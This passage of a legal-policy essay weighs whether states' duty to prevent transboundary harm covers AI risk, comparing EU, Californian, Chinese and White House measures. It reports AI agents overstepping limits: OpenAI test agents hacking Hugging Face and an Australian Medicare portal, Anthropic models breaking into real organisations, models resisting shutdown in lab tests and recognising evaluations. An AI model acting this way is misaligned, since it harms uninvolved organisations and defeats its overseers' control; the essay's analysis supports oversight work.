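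Anthropic's finding is harder for outsiders to check than a published trial. The UN panel observes that developers largely design their own safety evaluations, set their own risk thresholds, and choose much of the test data that governments see. A court could not treat such a finding as established science, as courts have treated the IPCC's findings. But it could ask why a company would pay for safeguards against a danger it thought imaginary. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. They acted on roughly the standard of evidence that the ICJ calls plausible indications.

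The UN panel lists the malicious use of biology by non-state actors among its evidence gaps. It says studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but the extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood". That passage may come closest, of everything published on AI, to what the seabed chamber described in 2011, a sign of danger with insufficient evidence of its scale.

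So the evidence of biological harm meets the low threshold. Its status as reliable evidence of a risk is open to dispute, because the main public experiment is inconclusive and the more worrying findings come from the companies themselves. The gravity of the possible harm does not make that evidence more reliable.

A larger trial with 2026 models, including some participants with laboratory training, would do more than anything else to change this judgment. If AI clearly helped the participants, that would be reliable evidence of a risk. If even trained people gained nothing from the best models, a government could reasonably relax, at least until the next generation of models. The UN panel cannot be expected to cover the whole subject, because its mandate excludes military uses and it treats biological risks as outside its scope where they concern the military domain.

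### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The report's assessment in February 2026 was that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

The UN panel sounded more worried five months later. It noted that AI systems in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also found that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

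Even researchers who study AI risk disagree about how much the laboratory tests prove. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, some of them at the AI Security Institute, criticised this research by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and were too ready to see human motives in an animal's behaviour. Similarly, a model that lies in a scenario designed to elicit lying may just be continuing the story it was given.

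The July incidents partly answer that criticism because nobody staged them. The OpenAI agents had been set a hacking test, so they were supposed to attack something, but nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This suggests that a system trained to get high scores may break rules to get them, without any hostility to people or any wish to survive. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

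Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence that models depart from their instructions. If a company mistakenly connects a hacking test to real organisations, a model that attacks them may only be doing as it was told. Such an accident of supervision could still do serious damage.

Even the OpenAI case meets only half of the definition. The agents operated outside their developer's control for a time, but OpenAI then moved to contain them. The graver danger also requires that a system be able to prevent people from regaining control and have some reason to do so, and sceptics dispute both of these steps.

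Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, still says that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a system that could outwit all of humanity is probably a long way off. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence in his sense, so his argument is relevant to the risk of extinction but hardly to lesser failures of control.

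In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative when researchers do not know whether the true risk is zero. They consider catastrophic loss of control by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They would rather prepare society to withstand many kinds of failure than restrict the technology on the basis of one theory. A government could accept all of this and still have a duty to investigate, since finding out whether a risk is zero requires further research.

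Opinion surveys are often cited on the other side. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some respondents how likely future AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. The answers change with the wording of the question, so they are not estimates in the sense that the IPCC's are.

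Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part (2,778 people), and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey also predates the systems that caused the July incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts more recently, in the spring of 2026, but asked them when AI would outperform nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. The median answer was 2050, assuming that it happens before 2100. This forecast is not evidence about whether such a system would be dangerous.

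In court, surveys of this kind help to establish that the risk is plausible, because they show that the fear is not confined to a fringe. But they are not indications, because a researcher's guess about the future is not an observation. A lawyer trying to satisfy the ICJ's test would do better to start with the Hugging Face incident.

The evidence of harm from agents that exceed their instructions, where people can still stop the damage, is about as strong as the evidence of cyber harm, and much of it is the same. The evidence of permanent loss of control probably just meets the low threshold, because competent researchers can explain how it might happen and have observed some of the behaviour it would require, but a court could reasonably disagree. That evidence falls far short of the highest threshold, which requires experts to recognise that the harm is highly probable, because some experts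 dispute the mechanism.

The evidence of AI risk would be considerably stronger if an agent kept itself running on outside computers after its developer tried to stop it, or if an examination of a model's internal workings revealed stable aims that its developers had not intended. The evidence would be weaker if developers found ways of controlling their systems that independent testers could not defeat over several generations of models. Good behaviour in an ordinary safety test would be less reassuring, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

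## What the duty would require of a state with AI developers

If a court decided that the duty to prevent harm covers AI, and that the evidence of danger was strong enough, it would still have to decide what a state must do about the AI companies on its territory. It would probably start from paragraphs 281 to 299 of the United Nations text of the ICJ's opinion, which set out the elements of due diligence. The Court wrote them for emissions, but most apply fairly easily to AI. Existing laws cover several of them, though the AI laws of the EU, California and China all lack a duty to warn other countries.

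### The elements in AI terms

A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement (para. 281). For AI, that means rules that bind developers, an office with enough engineers to apply them, and penalties large enough to deter a very rich company. The rules also have to cover the activity that creates the risk, so a law that covers only chatbots on sale to the public is not enough if the risk comes from an agent that a company is still testing.

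The state must also back its rules with effective monitoring of private operators (para. 282). The main record of what an AI agent does during a test is its developer's own logs, so officials need either access to those logs or a law that makes the company search them. A duty to report incidents isn't enough by itself, because a company that doesn't look for intrusions may not know it has any to report.

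The duty to pursue scientific information (para. 283) is easier to apply to AI. A government could fund a public testing institute, as the United Kingdom does, or require companies to hand over their test results. The Court also expects states to share technical knowledge (para. 285), and AI institutes could do this by exchanging test methods.

A developer trains a model and uses it internally before releasing it, so a risk assessment done just before release comes too late for anything that goes wrong during training or internal use. The Court let states assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities, but it wanted separate assessments of "particularly significant" projects (para. 298). A regulator could similarly set standard tests for every large model and require a separate assessment before a training run far bigger than any earlier one, or before a company lets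 an unreleased agent use the live internet.

For AI, the duty to notify and consult other states about planned activities (para. 299) would mostly concern new models. If a new model could find flaws in software that hospitals in many countries use, other governments would need to know before its release, while there was still time to repair the software.

States must also co-operate, and they have some discretion over how. The Court added that a government may not use this discretion to present its effort "as an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny" (para. 306). The Court was discussing climate policy, but under the same reasoning a government would have some difficulty defending an AI policy that consisted mostly of companies' promises.

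What a state owes under each heading depends on its means and rises as its capacity grows (para. 292). The United States and China would owe the most. A country with no AI company of its own would still have duties if a foreign developer trained models in a data centre there, because the training would be under its jurisdiction.

### The EU, American states and China

The EU's AI Act covers more of this list than any other law. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger of serious harm across the EU market. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run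 its own evaluations, and tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. None of its articles mentions extinction, but its preamble lists models that copy themselves and the difficulty of keeping models in line with human intentions among the risks to watch. A regulator would have a legal basis for examining those dangers.

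The Act has a bigger gap for unreleased models. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so an agent that a company runs only on its own computers could stay outside the Act for months.

The Act cannot discharge another state's duty either. The ICJ requires each state to have a national system for activities under its own jurisdiction, so the United States needs its own rules even though the Commission supervises American companies because they sell in Europe. The EU also has little reason to protect people in Australia or Kenya.

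In the United States, the binding laws come from individual states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under international law, the conduct of a federation's member states counts as the federation's own, so the United States could cite these states' laws in its defence.

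California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In California, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess each new model against it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Unlike the EU Act, the law clearly covers internal use, because developers must send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. But "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The customary duty applies from significant harm, a far lower threshold, so the United States could be in breach even if a company complied fully with California's law.

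Under China's main rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service capable of shaping opinion. The authorities can later suspend the service. These requirements are close to the prior assessment that the ICJ described, and in practice they let officials keep a product off the market. But much of the assessment concerns the model's output, and the rules exempt developers that do not serve the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company could test a dangerous agent internally, or offer it only abroad, without being subject to them.

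### Promises to the White House

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials examine the most advanced models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The detailed rules are not public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in August to clear up confusion about the rules. The rules may be good, but other governments cannot tell whether they are, and under the ICJ's opinion courts should judge diligence objectively.

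The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed it, along with Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this.

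The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording fits recent accidents better than California's law does, because a company whose model did this would break the promise even if nobody was hurt.

However, nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are useful, but a company that misses one breaks no law.

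The accord could still have a legal effect, perhaps an unintended one. Non-binding standards can help show what diligence requires (para. 287), so if six leading companies all show that outside audits are feasible, a government will find it harder to argue that requiring them would be unreasonable. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

| Element | EU AI Act | California's law | China's 2023 rules | White House accord |
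|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules and penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring of developers | Commission can demand documents and test models | Mostly through companies' own reports | Yes, for public services | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Assessment before release | Yes | Yes, by the company | Yes, with an official filing | Monitoring during training, with no duty to tell the government |
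| Coverage of internal use | Limited | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Official power to stop a model | Yes, once it is on the market | No | Yes, for public services | No |
| Notice to affected foreign states | No | No | No | No |

Congress may add to this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November after a campaign in which AI was a major issue. The president, who prefers self-policing, would still have to sign their bills, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

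### The Medicare portal

An intrusion in June 2026 shows how a claim under the duty might proceed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of the internal program files and left a small test file there.

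OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching its old test runs. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September.

Australia's first difficulty would be the kind of harm. Its claim is close to hopeless under the environmental duty, because a copied file causes no pollution, but it is arguable under the wider Corfu Channel rule.

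The size of the harm would not help Australia's case. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, rated the impact "low". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the incident "relatively minor", and reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, with no evidence that it reached patients' records. Australia could reply that the duty concerns risk, and that an agent that would break into a statistics server might also break into a hospital's. That is a fair point, but the other side would start by quoting Australia's own ministers.

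American officials almost certainly knew in general terms that advanced models could break into computers. Crowell & Moring thinks Trump's June order was a reaction to that danger. Any claim that officials knew about this intrusion at the time is weak, because OpenAI itself did not know until August.

It is arguable whether they should have known that an agent might start hacking while looking up health statistics. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real organisations since April, but the company did not disclose this until the end of July. A federal rule requiring companies to report intrusions would have revealed the pattern by June only if it had also required them to search their logs.

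In June, no US federal law required a developer to monitor the agents it was testing. The June order was voluntary and concerned public releases, and the accord came three months later. The main federal law on computer crime punishes intentional intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. California's reporting rules were in force, but they cover loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury.

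At least one proposed law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not have covered the breach either, because the Medicare agent was an unreleased model under evaluation. The Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, but it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains.

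Australia could blame the United States for failing to make developers monitor their agents and report intrusions promptly. It is settled, at least for environmental harm, that such an omission counts as the state's own. It is arguable whether the omission was a breach in June 2026, and the answer depends on what a diligent government would have required by then.

OpenAI's later conduct helps Australia on this point because it shows that the precaution was feasible. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that by October the company was monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet, and that it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Searching old records is much more expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that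 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on it, which a small developer could not afford.

The United States would answer that this is hindsight, which is a reasonable defence for the June breach. That defence weakens with time because the standard of diligence rises with knowledge. OpenAI has now warned more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If a similar breach happened in December 2026 and federal law still required no monitoring, Australia would have a much stronger case.

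The late warning is a separate complaint. In Corfu Channel, Albania was at fault for not warning ships about mines it must have known were there. The ICJ's rule on notice concerns planned activities, so it fits an unexpected intrusion badly, and there is no public sign that American officials knew before Australia did. Australia therefore has a weak claim that the United States failed to warn it, but an arguable one that the United States should have required OpenAI to do so.

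If Australia got this far, it could ask for a declaration that the United States had broken the law, an assurance that it would regulate such testing, and perhaps a formal apology. OpenAI has apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), but that does not count as an apology from the United States. Australia could also claim the cost of its investigation. The United States would try to reduce that sum by arguing that the portal was old and had a flaw that, according to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, took no great sophistication to exploit.

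A lawsuit against the United States has weak prospects, and domestic law is the more promising remedy for a minor breach. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1986, so Australia would need US consent or a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese instead complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's head. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that his government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 and might now toughen them. Australia is also considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

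The claim is weak mainly because the harm is not plainly environmental. If the same agent had entered the control system of an Australian waterworks and sent untreated sewage into a river, the harm would plainly have been environmental, and Australia could have used the same gaps in American law to support a serious claim.

### Whether diligence can require a ban

Both climate opinions let states choose how to meet their obligations, and neither bans a fuel. Phase-outs in international environmental law have usually required a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, for example, requires its parties to stop producing and consuming the main ozone-depleting substances on a fixed schedule (para. 323 of the United Nations text). The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover activities that international law does not prohibit. They are based on the assumption that the dangerous activity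 will usually go ahead, subject to conditions.

The counter-argument is that a state must use "all the means at its disposal", which include refusing permission. A state can choose between measures only while more than one would work. If testing, monitoring and an emergency shutdown would all fail to control a grave and irreversible risk, refusal is the only diligent course left. The 2001 articles support this argument because they require prior authorisation and call for the state to end it, where necessary, if the operator breaks the conditions.

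This reasoning is sound and consistent with the opinions. Governments can cut emissions gradually, so neither court considered an activity that no lesser measure could control. But the argument depends on showing that the lesser measures would fail, which is hard to do.

Engineers can test a model that already exists by attacking its safeguards, watching what it does and reporting whether the safeguards held. They cannot do this for a capability that does not yet exist, such as superintelligence in its older sense of an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or a system that designs its own successors without human help.

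In the United States, two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the development of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, and would ban superintelligence. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are in committee.

The customary duty almost certainly does not require that pause. The bills use the same computing threshold at which the EU Act starts to require testing, and companies have sold models above it for years. To find that the duty requires the pause, a court would have to hold that every state that allowed those sales was in breach. The amount of computing is also a poor guide to whether lesser measures would fail.

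A ban limited to superintelligence is harder to dismiss, but the claim that states are already obliged to impose one is weak. The claimant would have to prove that no safeguard could control a machine nobody has built. Under the ICJ's scale, a state facing such poor evidence must take the risk seriously but does not have to ban its source.

Yet waiting for better evidence may defeat the purpose of precaution. If the danger is that people could not regain control of such a system, tests on the finished system come too late, and the last useful decision is whether to allow the training run that would produce it. States must also consider long-term risks (para. 275), and a government that postponed that decision until the system existed would be disregarding this risk.

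Requiring permission in stages answers both points better than a permanent ban or no rule at all. Before each large step, the developer would have to show what the new system might be able to do and how people would stay in control of it. The regulator would refuse if nobody could describe a safeguard with a reasonable chance of working, and could reconsider when somebody did. A state would not breach the duty merely by failing to ban a hypothetical system, but it might if it had no legal power to refuse when a company proposed to build one.

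In December 2026 the United States had no federal statute that gave officials this power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe two proposals that would supply it:

- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as release. Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow and insist on human oversight, which would in effect allow them to ban fully automated AI research.

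The SAFE AI Act comes closer to requiring permission in stages, which matters because a licence needed only for release does not control what a company builds and uses in private. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a system almost at once. Hashim considers the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

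A ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere, so a general prohibition would need a treaty, like those on ozone-depleting substances and, in 1972, biological weapons. The ICJ said that the customary duties help determine whether states must take further collective action, including new treaties (para. 307). If that reasoning covers AI, a duty to negotiate over a ban is easier to defend than a duty to impose one alone. States would not have to reach agreement, but a government that refused to discuss a ban at all would have trouble showing good faith.
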